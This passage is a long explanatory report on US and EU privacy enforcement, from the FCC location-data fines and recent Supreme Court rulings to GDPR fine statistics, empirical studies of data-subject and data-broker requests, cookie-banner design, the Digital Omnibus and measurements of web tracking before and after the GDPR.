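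By 2009 even some supporters thought this approach had reached its limits. CDT's *Comments of the Center for Democracy & Technology* (2009) credits the FTC's "notice, choice and security regime" with progress but urges the agency to apply the full set of principles. In *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, Cate instead argued for fewer procedures and more "substantive restrictions on data processing designed to prevent specific harms".

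These critics disagree about the remedy, but both describe a regulator whose power depends mostly on what companies say. A company could announce that it might share customers' data with any partner for any purpose, and then do so without violating the ban on deception, because the announcement would be true. The FTC also could not use that ban to make a company show customers their files if the company had never offered to.

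### Fining phone companies for selling location data

A statute does allow the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, to penalise a first violation. Until 2019 AT&T and Verizon sold customers' location data through intermediaries to firms such as roadside assistance services. In 2018 reporters revealed that the company Securus was using such data to locate phones for law enforcement. Officers were supposed to upload a warrant or similar document first, but one Missouri sheriff got the data after uploading irrelevant files.

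The FCC concluded that the carriers had failed to take reasonable steps to protect the data. In 2024 it ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. It also fined T-Mobile about $80 million and Sprint about $12 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

A company that receives such an order can pay and appeal, in which case appeal judges review the FCC's evidence without a jury and defer to its findings of fact. Or it can withhold payment and wait for the Justice Department to sue. The department has five years to sue but is not required to. If it does, the company can have a jury trial, which considers the case anew.

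All four carriers paid and appealed. They argued that the FCC had denied them the jury trial that the Seventh Amendment guarantees in civil suits over more than $20. They had a recent precedent in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from imposing fraud penalties through in-house hearings. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted AT&T's argument, but two other appeals courts rejected the same argument from Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint.

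In the Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), decided on 4 June, eight of the nine justices upheld the FCC's procedure. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a company must have the chance of a jury trial before anyone finally settles what it owes, but not before an agency states its own view. The SEC's penalties failed because the SEC could collect them immediately, for example from someone's wages. An FCC order is different in two respects:

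1. It creates no obligation to pay. The FCC cannot seize assets or charge interest, and it cannot hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings.
2. It settles no facts. If the Justice Department sues, it has to prove the whole case to a jury as if the FCC had never looked at it.

Justice Thomas, the only dissenter, agreed with this reading of the Constitution for future cases but objected that nobody had told the carriers about it. The FCC's orders stated that each company "IS LIABLE" and that payment "shall be made" within 30 days. When the carriers paid, no carrier had ever received a jury trial in such a case, and several courts had refused to reconsider the FCC's legal conclusions. Thomas thought the carriers deserved another chance. The majority left open whether they could get a refund.

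The FCC kept its power to fine because the Supreme Court found that its fines are not binding. It is unclear how much this will weaken the agency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) points out that few carriers had ever refused to pay, and that the FCC can still subject a company to a long investigation and publish detailed findings against it. Many companies would probably rather settle. But the Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay. The Justice Department, which has its own priorities and limited staff, would then decide which privacy fines to take to trial. At least eleven other federal statutes have similar procedures, so the ruling affects much more than phone companies.

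### Commissioners whom the president can fire

Later that month the Supreme Court removed most of what had made the FTC independent. Since 1914 a president had been able to dismiss an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without alleging any of these. She was told only that her staying on was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

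On 29 June 2026 the justices ruled six to three that the dismissal was lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning: an agency exercises the president's own power when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues on the government's behalf, so the president must be able to remove the people who run it. In a separate ruling the same day, the justices made an exception for the Federal Reserve, but members of dozens of other commissions have probably lost their protection too.

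In the United States, a regulator that can punish companies probably can no longer be independent of the president. One that only investigates and reports, like the commission in the 1974 bill, might still be independent, although the justices did not decide that. Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners before an agency can act, which would give senators some influence because they confirm nominees. But such a rule can also block needed action. The Consumer Product Safety Commission went without a quorum for about a year, and unsafe products could stay on sale in the meantime.

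By contrast, the GDPR requires each supervisory authority to act with "complete independence". The CJEU has enforced this requirement, ruling in 2014, under the directive that preceded the GDPR, that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's six-year term early. A supervisory authority can also fine a company for a first violation. European regulators therefore have independence and the power to fine on paper, and their main problem is capacity.

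### Eight years of GDPR fines

The law firm CMS keeps a public database of GDPR fines, and its *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) counts 3,062 of them up to 1 March 2026. The 2,685 fines with complete information total about €6.11 billion, an average of €2.28 million. The real number of fines is probably much higher, because some countries do not publish every decision.

A few very large fines pull the average far above the typical fine. Ireland, where Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and many other technology companies have their European headquarters, issued nine of the ten largest. The largest was €1.2 billion, against Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The nine add up to about €3.9 billion, nearly two-thirds of the total. Without them the average falls to about €0.8 million, and a few other large fines raise even that figure.

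Spain has published the most fines in every edition of the report, followed this year by Italy, Romania and Poland. Many of the fines are small. Spain often fines private individuals and small associations, typically for security cameras that film too much, and regulators across Europe fine hotels, bars and restaurants for the same mistake. Such fines are more likely than a case against Meta to change what an ordinary business does, since a bar owner may well hear about a fine on the next street. But few of them deal with the large-scale tracking that legislators had in mind in 2016.

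A fine that has been announced may also remain unpaid. By early 2026 the Irish regulator had collected only about €20 million of the roughly €4 billion it had imposed. Companies can appeal, and an Irish fine, like an FCC order, cannot be enforced without going to court. If a company does not appeal within 28 days, the Irish regulator can ask a court to confirm the fine itself, and the judge will normally do so, whereas the FCC depends on the Justice Department to take up the case.

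Courts have set aside or cut some large fines. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over its advertising, but in March 2026 the country's Administrative Court set the fine aside and sent the case back to the regulator. CMS's total rose by only €488 million in a year when Ireland fined TikTok €530 million, presumably because CMS removed Amazon's fine. In 2020, a German court cut a fine against the telecoms company 1&1 from €9.55 million to €900,000.

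The privacy group noyb calculated from the regulators' own figures that about 1.3 percent of their cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Small budgets are part of the reason. The Irish regulator's budget was about €28 million in 2024, which Meta earns in less than two hours.

### One lead authority for each company

A company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with one regulator, the lead authority in the country of its main European establishment. This spares it from 27 separate investigations. A complaint goes through these steps:

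1. A person complains to their own national authority, which passes the case to the lead authority.
2. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
3. They have four weeks to object.
4. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the national regulators settle the dispute by a binding vote in the European Data Protection Board.
5. The lead authority issues the final decision, and any fine, on that basis.

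The objections have mattered a great deal. In four Irish cases, the other regulators pushed the fine far above the Irish proposal:

| Case | Irish proposal | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal ground for advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, legal ground for advertising (2023) | €18–23 million | €180 million |
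| Facebook, data transfers to the US (2023) | No fine | €1.2 billion |

The Irish regulator proposed fines totalling at most €109 million, and the final fines totalled €1.8 billion. Critics took this as evidence that a small country was reluctant to punish companies that bring it jobs and tax revenue. Such reluctance would compromise the regulator's independence, even though no minister could overrule it. But the regulator may have read the law more narrowly than the other authorities did. The gap has also closed since then. The other authorities raised no objections to Ireland's €310 million fine against LinkedIn in 2024 or its €530 million fine against TikTok in 2025.

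Delay has been a more lasting problem. In May 2018 a French group filed the complaint that led to the LinkedIn fine, which came more than six years later. National procedures differ on basic questions, such as whether the person who complained may see the file, and the GDPR sets no deadline for investigations.

The EU adopted a regulation on cross-border procedure in November 2025, and authorities must apply it from April 2027. It sets common rules on which complaints are admissible and on the parties' right to be heard before a decision. An investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, or 12 under a simplified procedure and 27 in the most complex cases. The LinkedIn case would have exceeded even the 27-month limit by years. The regulation does not give authorities more staff, and noyb warned during the negotiations that extra procedural steps could slow cases down.

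### Would a company fear the fine?

A company that cares only about money will obey the law if the probability of a fine, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain from breaking it. Suppose a shop makes €50,000 a year by illegally selling its customer list, and has a 2 percent chance each year of a €500,000 fine. The expected fine is €10,000 a year, so the shop keeps selling. The regulator could deter it by raising either the fine above €2.5 million or the chance of a fine above 10 percent.

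The probability that a violation leads to a fine is hard to estimate. The 1.3 percent that noyb calculated doesn't measure this, because many complaints are unfounded and many violations never lead to a complaint. Meta's advertising is easier to analyse because it did lead to a fine. From May 2018 to April 2023, Meta relied on its contract with users as the legal ground for personalised advertising. In January 2023, Ireland fined it €390 million (about $410 million) for this on Facebook and Instagram together.

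Advertisers in Europe paid Meta more than $100 billion during those five years. Meta therefore came out ahead if relying on the invalid legal basis raised its European revenue by more than about 0.4 percent.

Nobody outside Meta knows how much it gained by not asking Europeans for consent, but a change Apple made allows a rough estimate. In 2021 Apple began making iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, roughly 8 percent of its revenue. If asking Europeans for consent from 2018 had cost Meta the same share of its revenue there, breaking the law was worth at least $8 billion, about twenty times the fine. This could be too high, because many Europeans might have agreed if asked, or too low, because Apple's change did not stop Meta from using what people do on Facebook itself. But even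 a tenth of that gain, $800 million, would be nearly twice the fine.

The maximum fine, 4 percent of worldwide turnover, would have been about $4.7 billion. At $1.6 billion a year, Meta's gain would have passed that after about three years, but the decision took four years and seven months. A regulator that decided within two years could have taken away the entire gain without exceeding the limit. In this example, the delay was as much of a problem as the size of the fine.

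The sum leaves out Meta's spending on lawyers, some lost goodwill and the two changes it had to make to its legal basis. Meta also could not have known in 2018 how the case would end. That uncertainty probably made the violation look even cheaper, since the Irish drafts accepted Meta's main argument and proposed fining it at most €59 million, for unclear privacy information.

### What regulators say fines leave out

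Regulators object that fines are a poor measure of their work. The Irish authority closes more than 10,000 cases a year, most of them without a formal decision. If a bank refuses to show a customer her file but gives in after a phone call from the regulator, she gets the file within weeks. A fine might take years, and the money would go to the state. Regulators also advise companies before they launch a product, and nobody records the violations this prevents.

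This is a reasonable argument for individual complaints, and it fits CMS's point that complaints by employees, customers and others start many of the investigations. It is less convincing for large companies. If a regulator settles 50 complaints about the same practice one at a time, the company may satisfy those 50 people and continue the practice with everyone else. Only the regulator can see that pattern, and a settlement usually creates no public record for others to check.

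Orders are a stronger example than settlements. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. Meta paused for almost a year and came back with clearer notices and a simpler objection form. That August the regulator went to the Irish High Court over X's use of European posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend that use. Both cases changed what a large company was doing within weeks, without a fine. Meta and X also had offices in Dublin and millions of European users to lose, whereas Clearview AI, which ignored several such orders, had neither.

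## Rights that individuals must exercise and duties that apply by default

A right to object, like a right to see or delete a file, has no effect until someone uses it, whereas a default duty binds an organisation whether or not anyone asks. When X agreed in August 2024 to stop training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts, the agreement also covered people who had never heard of the dispute. Without the Irish regulator's intervention, each of them would have had to find the right setting and switch it off.

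Suppose a law gives a shop's 10,000 customers the right to have their old purchase records deleted. If 15 percent of them ask and the shop carries out 80 percent of the requests, it deletes the records of 1,200 people. If the law instead tells the shop to delete everyone's records after two years, and the shop does so for only half of them, it deletes the records of 5,000 people. The duty protects about four times as many people, although the shop obeys it less reliably.

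### How many people use their rights

The figure of 15 percent is realistic. *The Gap Between Data Rights Ideals and Reality* (Potter, Corren and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 201 studies, news articles and other sources on whether data rights work. In one survey from before the GDPR took effect, about 40 percent of people said they would "definitely" use the right to deletion. One and two years later, only about 15 percent had used it. In another survey, 7 percent had ever moved their data from one service to another. Some companies reported no access requests and fewer than ten deletion requests in a year.

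People who did not act said they trusted the company, did not mind, or found the task too tedious to be worth it. People acted more often when it was easy or when they cared a lot about the data. About two-thirds of US consumers had opted out of marketing emails from online shops, which usually takes a click or two, and some customers of genetic testing companies closely followed changes to the terms and downloaded their results.

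California's figures on data brokers seem to contradict this, but they count requests, not people. Data brokers are companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct dealings, and California makes them register every year and report how many requests they receive. According to *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026), brokers reported 58 million deletion requests and 99 million opt-out requests for 2024, but only 4 million access requests. Someone who wants no broker to hold or sell their data has to ask every one of them, and some people pay a service to do it. If everyone who asked for deletion had written to all 535 registered brokers, the 58 million requests would have come from only about 108,000 people.

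### How many organisations reply

Researchers have been sending data requests and counting the replies since before the GDPR applied. Most of the figures below come from the lists of earlier studies in *Let My Data Go* and *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025). Since 2020, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has let residents see their data, have it deleted and stop its sale.

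| Year | Law | Organisations asked | Request | Replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | European law before the GDPR | 119 websites | Access | 77% |
| 2016 | European law before the GDPR | 144 phone apps | Access | 55% |
| 2015–2019 | The same, then the GDPR | 216–224 phone apps | Access | 77–83% |
| 2018 | GDPR | 229 websites | Moving data elsewhere | 75% |
| 2018 | GDPR | 36 tracking companies | Access | 58% |
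| 2019 | GDPR | 55 websites | Access | 93% |
| 2020 | GDPR | 317 websites | Access | 71% |
| 2021 | GDPR | 40 websites | Access | 93% |
| 2021 | GDPR | 109 websites, with an IP address as the only proof of identity | Access | 57%, all refusals |
| 2023 | CCPA | 109 Android apps | Access | 73% |
| 2024 | GDPR and CCPA | 20 people-search websites | Access and deletion | 82–100% |
| 2024–2025 | CCPA | 454 data brokers | Access | 57% |
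| 2025 | CCPA | 322 data brokers | Deletion | 30% |
| 2025 | CCPA | 358 data brokers | Opt-out | 86% |

The table is a poor basis for ranking laws or industries, because researchers count replies differently. *Lessons in VCR Repair* (Samarin, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) has its own list, which gives the 36 tracking companies a response rate of 89 percent rather than 58. In that list, the phone apps of 2015–2019 drop from around 80 percent to between 19 and 26, probably because it counts only satisfactory answers. Even the rate for the 109 Android apps, which Samarin and colleagues put at 73 percent, appears as 81 percent in the two later lists. The table does support the weaker conclusion that, in most tests, between a tenth and a half of organisations never answered. Well-known websites where the person had an account tended to do better than companies that operate out of sight.

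### Two tests of California's data brokers

Individual rights are hard to use against data brokers because few people know which brokers hold a file on them. For the access study, a California resident on the research team sent a request in their own name to every broker on the 2024 register. The register had 543 entries, and 454 brokers remained after the team removed duplicates, dead websites, bounced emails and a few others. Of these, 57 percent replied, and 51.5 percent did so within the legal limit of 45 days. Another 69 acknowledged the request but sent nothing further. Brokers with a web form replied more often (71.5 percent) than those that took requests by email (42.4 percent).

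Only 22 brokers sent any data. Most of the others that replied said they held none, which an outsider cannot check. Nearly all the brokers required a name and email address, and 42 percent required at least part of a home address. Forty-five asked for something more sensitive, such as a selfie, an identity card or a Social Security number. Six asked for the full Social Security number, and only two of those answered. The researcher gave personal details to several hundred companies that apparently had no file on that person. Sending the requests took just under ten hours, or about 27 minutes for each broker that sent data.

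The later study, which ran from October to December 2025, tested the more popular requests. It used two invented Californians, a man in his thirties who wanted his data deleted and a woman in her sixties who wanted to opt out of the sale of hers. If the researchers had used their own names, a broker might have looked them up and guessed what they were doing.

Of the 322 brokers that received a deletion request, 97 (30 percent) reported what they had done with it, as the state's regulations require. The rate for opt-outs was 86 percent, but the two figures are not comparable. The team counted the page that appears after someone submits a form as an answer to an opt-out request but not to a deletion request, because the words "request received" don't show whether the broker deleted anything. Only 34 brokers confirmed by email that they had processed the opt-out, and 66 reported that they had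 found no data.

Some replies were worse than no reply. Three brokers began sending marketing emails to the invented people. About eight confirmed that they had deleted data about a man who did not exist. One attached a sample of its records that included information about real people. For opt-out requests, 22 percent of brokers tried to verify the person's identity, which the regulations forbid so that anyone can opt out easily. California's privacy agency fined Ford $375,703 in early 2026 for requiring people to verify their identity before opting out.

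Because the people were invented, brokers had no data about them to delete, and the study could measure only whether brokers answered requests. Some brokers may have spotted the false identities and ignored the requests. The team also excluded more than 80 brokers that demanded details it could not or would not invent, and 45 that offered no way to request deletion. Counting those 45 as failures would lower the response rate for deletion requests from 30 to 26 percent.

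Even for two computer science students, the deletion requests took about 25 hours and the opt-outs about 20. That is more than a full working week, and the requests still left out at least a third of the register.

### What the replies leave out

An organisation can reply on time and still leave out much of what it holds. Samarin and colleagues tested for this by recording the data that 109 Android apps sent over the network, then asking the developers for a copy of everything they had collected. Sixty-nine developers gave a substantive answer. Of their apps, 55 had collected identifiers, such as a device code, that the developer did not disclose, and 21 had collected location data that the developer did not disclose. This is better evidence than a count of replies, because the researchers knew what a complete answer should contain.

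Large companies have similar gaps. Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, examined what Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp sent to two long-standing users. Two users are a very small sample, but none of the seven companies met every requirement. Amazon sent one user 15,906 files in 212 folders with no overview page. In 2023 it also provided 44 files containing data from 2018 or earlier that it had left out of its 2018 response. The users could not have noticed this omission without asking again five years later.

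### One request for every broker

To spare residents hours of form-filling, California lets them send a single deletion request to every registered data broker. The state's privacy agency built a portal for this under the Delete Act of 2023, called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened on 1 January 2026. Residents enter their name, date of birth, postcode, email addresses and phone numbers.

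Brokers had to start processing these deletion requests on 1 August 2026. They must collect new requests at least every 45 days and then have another 45 days to act. They must also keep deleting any new data they acquire about the person, so the person has to ask only once. A broker that fails to delete owes $200 per request per day, or $6 million for ignoring 1,000 requests for 30 days. From 2028, brokers must also undergo regular outside audits.

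There are no results from the portal yet. Brokers could lawfully take until the end of October to finish the first batch of requests, and in mid-November van Kempen and colleagues still described the portal's effectiveness as unknown and suggested testing it after six to twelve months. Measuring it should be easier than before because brokers have to report the outcome of each request.

The portal accepts only current residents of California, so everyone else, including former residents, still has to write to each broker. It does not cover dead people, although brokers sell their data too. Brokers can keep information from public government records, which the CCPA does not treat as personal. People who never hear about the portal stay in the brokers' databases. The Delete Act makes the right much easier to use, but brokers may still sell people's data by default.

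### Consent banners

EU law has the opposite default for cookies. Under the ePrivacy Directive, a website needs consent before it stores or reads tracking data on someone's device, with exceptions for what is strictly necessary. In 2019 the CJEU ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. Someone who does nothing should therefore not be tracked, although the company that wants the data designs the consent banner.

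Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, measured how the design of consent banners affects whether people consent. They collected the banners of 680 popular British websites that used one of five common consent tools, and found that only 11.8 percent met minimal legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. They also gave 40 people a browser extension that showed them different banners as they browsed. Removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the banner blocked the page had no effect on consent.

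Forty people is a small sample, but a much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Utz and colleagues (2019) varied the consent banner on a German website for more than 80,000 visitors. More people accepted tracking when the choice was a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately, and highlighting the "accept" button had a large effect. *(Un)informed Consent* estimates that fewer than one visitor in 1,000 would actively agree to tracking by other companies if websites left every box unticked and asked about each purpose, as the paper interprets the GDPR to require.

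Apple's tracking prompt on iPhones is the best-known case where refusing is as easy as accepting, since both buttons are the same size and either choice takes one tap per app. Analytics firms' estimates of the share of people who refuse range from about half to about three-quarters.

The consent rate can thus range from near zero to a large majority, depending on the design of the screen. Advertisers could fairly object that an unticked box is also weak evidence of what people want, because many who would tolerate tracking will not tick anything. But under the GDPR silence does not count as consent, so the company cannot rely on consent from people who ignore the box.

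Regulators can change the design of cookie banners for everyone at once. In January 2022 France's regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. Google added a "reject all" button in Europe a few months later. But refusing doesn't always work. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, tested 560 websites and found 27 that recorded consent after the visitor had explicitly refused.

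### A setting in the browser

A browser could answer the question once for every website. The first attempt at this, Do Not Track, failed. From about 2011, major browsers let people signal to websites that they did not want to be tracked, but no law required anyone to respect the signal. When Microsoft turned it on by default in 2012, advertising groups argued that it no longer expressed the user's choice and that they could ignore it. Most websites ignored it anyway, and Apple removed the setting from its browser in 2019.

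Its successor, the Global Privacy Control signal, has legal force in California, where businesses must treat it as a valid request to stop selling or sharing the person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general that it had, among other things, ignored the signal. People had to find a browser or extension that offered it. From January 2027 a new state law requires every browser to include such a setting, although the user still has to switch it on.

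### Drivers who asked for their data

The evidence so far makes individual rights look weak, but it mostly concerns people who want to be left alone. Rights of access work much better for collecting evidence. They can show an employee what the employer's software has recorded, which the employee rarely knows otherwise and a regulator may never check.

Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes two groups of Uber drivers who sued in Amsterdam, where the company has its international headquarters. Six of the drivers had asked for their data and for an explanation of how Uber's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and give meaningful information about certain automated decisions.

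Four other drivers had lost their accounts after Uber's software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement in the decision. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not proved that its reviewers had the information and authority to overrule the software. The burden of proof mattered as much as the right of access, since the drivers could not have shown what happened inside Uber's review team.

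The first platform worker whom an Italian court recognised as an employee had used an access request to obtain evidence, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The foundation notes that such requests are especially useful where courts have no procedure for making the other side hand over documents. Requests can also help a whole workforce. Szymczak, Thil and Trillo Párraga (2025) report on a project in Austria, Belgium, France, Poland and Spain that used access requests from food couriers and drivers to find out what data platforms collect, to help negotiate and monitor collective agreements. Max Schrems's campaign against Facebook also began with an access request, in 2011, which got him about 1,200 pages, including messages he had deleted.

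In these cases a few people made requests and many could benefit, so it matters less that few people use the right. But those who made requests usually had support from a union, a campaign group or a research project, and they stood to gain something valuable. A default duty and a right of access also support each other. For example, a company that keeps data longer than it should breaks a default duty, and an access request is one of the few ways an outsider can find out.

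### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU data rules, on 19 November 2025. It estimated that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Several of the proposed changes to the GDPR and the cookie rules would affect what people have to do for themselves.

**Access requests.** People currently don't need a reason to ask for their data. In 2023 the CJEU ruled that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of their dental records even though they wanted it for a claim against the dentist. The European Commission has proposed letting organisations refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. Some requests are opportunistic. In one case that reached the CJEU, a man signed up for a German optician's newsletter, asked for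 his data 13 days later and demanded €1,000 when the shop refused.

Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to four past workplace cases for the European Trade Union Institute, including those against Uber and Ola. Turki reports that they concluded employers would have more grounds to refuse and workers might need a lawyer just to get information their employer already holds. Ponce Del Castillo said that a worker could be "right about unlawful surveillance and still be unable to prove it".

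This is a legal argument by a trade union body, not a measured effect, and it is stronger for some cases than others. The Uber drivers wanted to know how software made decisions about them, which a court might well regard as a data protection purpose. The Italian worker used the data to prove an employment relationship, so an employer could much more easily refuse a similar request. But even a weak ground for refusal would help an employer, because the worker would have to challenge the refusal and wait. BEUC's *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus*, a position paper from the European consumer organisation, calls on legislators to reject the restriction altogether.

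The Commission wanted to move the cookie rules into the GDPR and oblige websites to respect a choice that people make once in their browser. Consumer and civil society groups welcomed this part of the package, though they disliked most of the rest. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that France and Germany opposed it, warning of harm to the European economy. When ambassadors discussed the idea in June 2026, they also raised the lack of an impact assessment, according to that month's draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

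The member states removed the browser signal in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), the cookie rules would instead stay in the ePrivacy Directive, with a closed list of six purposes that need no consent. These include counting a site's audience and measuring advertisements that depend only on the page someone is reading. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again.

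Some banners would therefore disappear, and people who refuse would see the rest less often. But someone who visits 50 websites with tracking banners would still have to refuse on each one, up to three times a year, whereas the Commission's signal would have let them choose once.

**AI training.** The member states also want to confirm that companies may rely on their legitimate interests, one of the GDPR's legal grounds, to train AI on personal data. People would keep a right to object, but as with Grok, the company could use their data by default unless they did. A late objection may achieve little, because a developer cannot easily remove data from a finished model. Under the June draft, if removing sensitive data such as health information would mean re-engineering the model, the developer would instead have to keep that data from appearing in the model's output.

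None of this is law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, and negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that their political groups were still far apart on 6 October. In March, national leaders asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, but Rudl does not expect Parliament's position until February 2027.

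## How far practice changed under the GDPR

A company can meet many of the GDPR's default duties with documents. It has to keep a register of what it does with personal data, publish a privacy notice, assess risky projects in writing and, in some cases, appoint a data protection officer. It could do all this and still collect the same data as before the GDPR took effect in 2018.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this kind of response symbolic compliance, in which an organisation sets up offices, policies and procedures that appear to comply with the law but do not change the conduct it targets. Edelman studied anti-discrimination law, where employers responded to a vague statute with equal opportunity officers and grievance procedures, and judges came to treat these as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. The law professor Ari Waldman applied the idea to privacy. Drawing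 on interviews inside technology companies, Waldman argued that privacy officers, impact assessments and outside audits often protected the company without changing the design of its products.

A company's own documents cannot show whether its compliance is more than symbolic, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Suppose a news site adds a long privacy notice and a cookie banner. If a reader refuses consent and their browser still contacts 20 advertising companies, the compliance is symbolic. If it contacts only two, practice has changed for readers who refuse. The average across all readers may still be 18, because most people click "accept".

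*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of research on EU data protection law, cites a survey of 6,579 popular websites across the EU. After the GDPR took effect, 84.5 percent had a privacy policy and 62.1 percent showed a consent notice, about 16 percentage points more than in January 2018. The survey found no significant change in how websites used other companies' cookies.

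### Trackers on websites

Tracking means collecting data about what someone does in one place and using or sharing it in another. Binns (2022), in *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things*, gives the example of Alice, who looks at wildlife books in an online shop and then reads a speech on a parliament's website. Each site can record her visit without tracking her. Tracking starts when someone, usually an advertising company whose code runs on many sites, joins the two records. While a page loads, an advertising exchange can send bidders the page's address and the visitor's identifiers, and the highest bidder's advert appears. Researchers mostly count how many such outside companies a page contacts.

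The simplest way to measure the change is to count trackers before and after the GDPR took effect. For *Clash of the Trackers*, Solomos, Ilia and colleagues (2019) used a scripted browser in the EU to load the home pages of popular websites six times between September 2017 and April 2019. For the 5,100 sites present in all six rounds, the median number of trackers fell from almost 10 in January 2018 to about half that.

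The effect looks smaller in the paper's other figures. The total number of links between sites and trackers fell by only 16 percent over the same period, from 86,875 to 72,722, and it had stood at 74,037 in September 2017. The sites with the most trackers must have cut very little. The study also had no comparison group, so the fall could have had other causes.

Difference-in-differences is the standard way to deal with that problem. Researchers take a group that the law covers and a similar group that it does not, measure the change in each, and subtract one change from the other. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, did this for 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019. Their averages work as an example:

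| | Trackers per site before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites under the GDPR | 16.6 | 22.8 | +6.2 |
| Other websites | 9.3 | 19.4 | +10.1 |
| Difference | | | −3.9 |

The number of trackers per site rose both on websites under the GDPR and on the others. If the websites under the GDPR had also added 10.1 trackers, they would have reached 26.7. They had 22.8, so the estimated effect is a reduction of about four trackers per site, or 15 percent. The reduction was clearest for trackers that both collect and share personal data, which the law should affect most. It was small for analytics trackers and limited for advertising trackers.

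The calculation assumes that without the law both groups would have added the same number of trackers. Nobody can check this, and it matters a lot because the groups started so far apart. The other websites more than doubled their trackers. If trackers on the EU websites would have grown in the same proportion, they would have reached about 35, and the law's effect would be 12 trackers, or about a third. If the other websites were catching up from a low base, the effect could be well below four. A larger, less complete sample of 29,735 websites gave similar results, which makes a fluke unlikely but does not test the assumption of equal growth.

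One team found that tracking fell and the other found that it rose, partly because they measured different kinds of visits. Solomos and colleagues sent a crawler to home pages, and a crawler that ignores the consent banner records only the trackers that load without consent. Miller and colleagues used reports from the browsers of real people, many of whom had presumably clicked "accept". The lists of trackers also differ. Miller and colleagues' list includes consent tools such as OneTrust and Cookiebot, so a website that installed a cookie banner to comply with the GDPR could gain a tracker in their count.

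The GDPR's measured effect also depends on when researchers looked. Garrett Johnson and two co-authors followed more than 27,000 websites and found that, a week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology companies for EU visitors. Most of that drop had disappeared by the end of 2018. A study that ended in June 2018 would have shown a success, and one that began in 2019 could easily have missed the drop.

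### An imperfect comparison group

European and non-European websites are a poor match both because their starting levels differ and because the GDPR also covers foreign websites that serve people in the EU. Some of these websites apply one policy worldwide for simplicity. Christian Peukert and colleagues, whose results Miller and colleagues summarise, found that tracking fell 7.9 percent on EU websites and 12.5 percent on non-EU ones. If the law also reduced tracking on non-EU websites, subtracting their change understates its effect.

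Other changes can also affect one group more than the other. Apple and Mozilla began blocking many tracking cookies in their browsers during these years. California's privacy law took effect in January 2020, so Miller and colleagues ended their analysis in December 2019.

Consent can also distort the data, because someone who refuses analytics cookies disappears from the site's statistics but may still be reading it. Samuel Goldberg and colleagues found that page views recorded by Adobe's analytics software fell by 11.7 percent within four months of the GDPR. They estimated that the true fall was between zero and 8.1 percent, after allowing for people who still visited but were no longer recorded.

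### Mobile apps

Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, compared 958,270 Android apps from Google's UK app store in 2017 with about a million from early 2020, when EU law still applied in Britain. They searched each app's code for the addresses of tracking companies.

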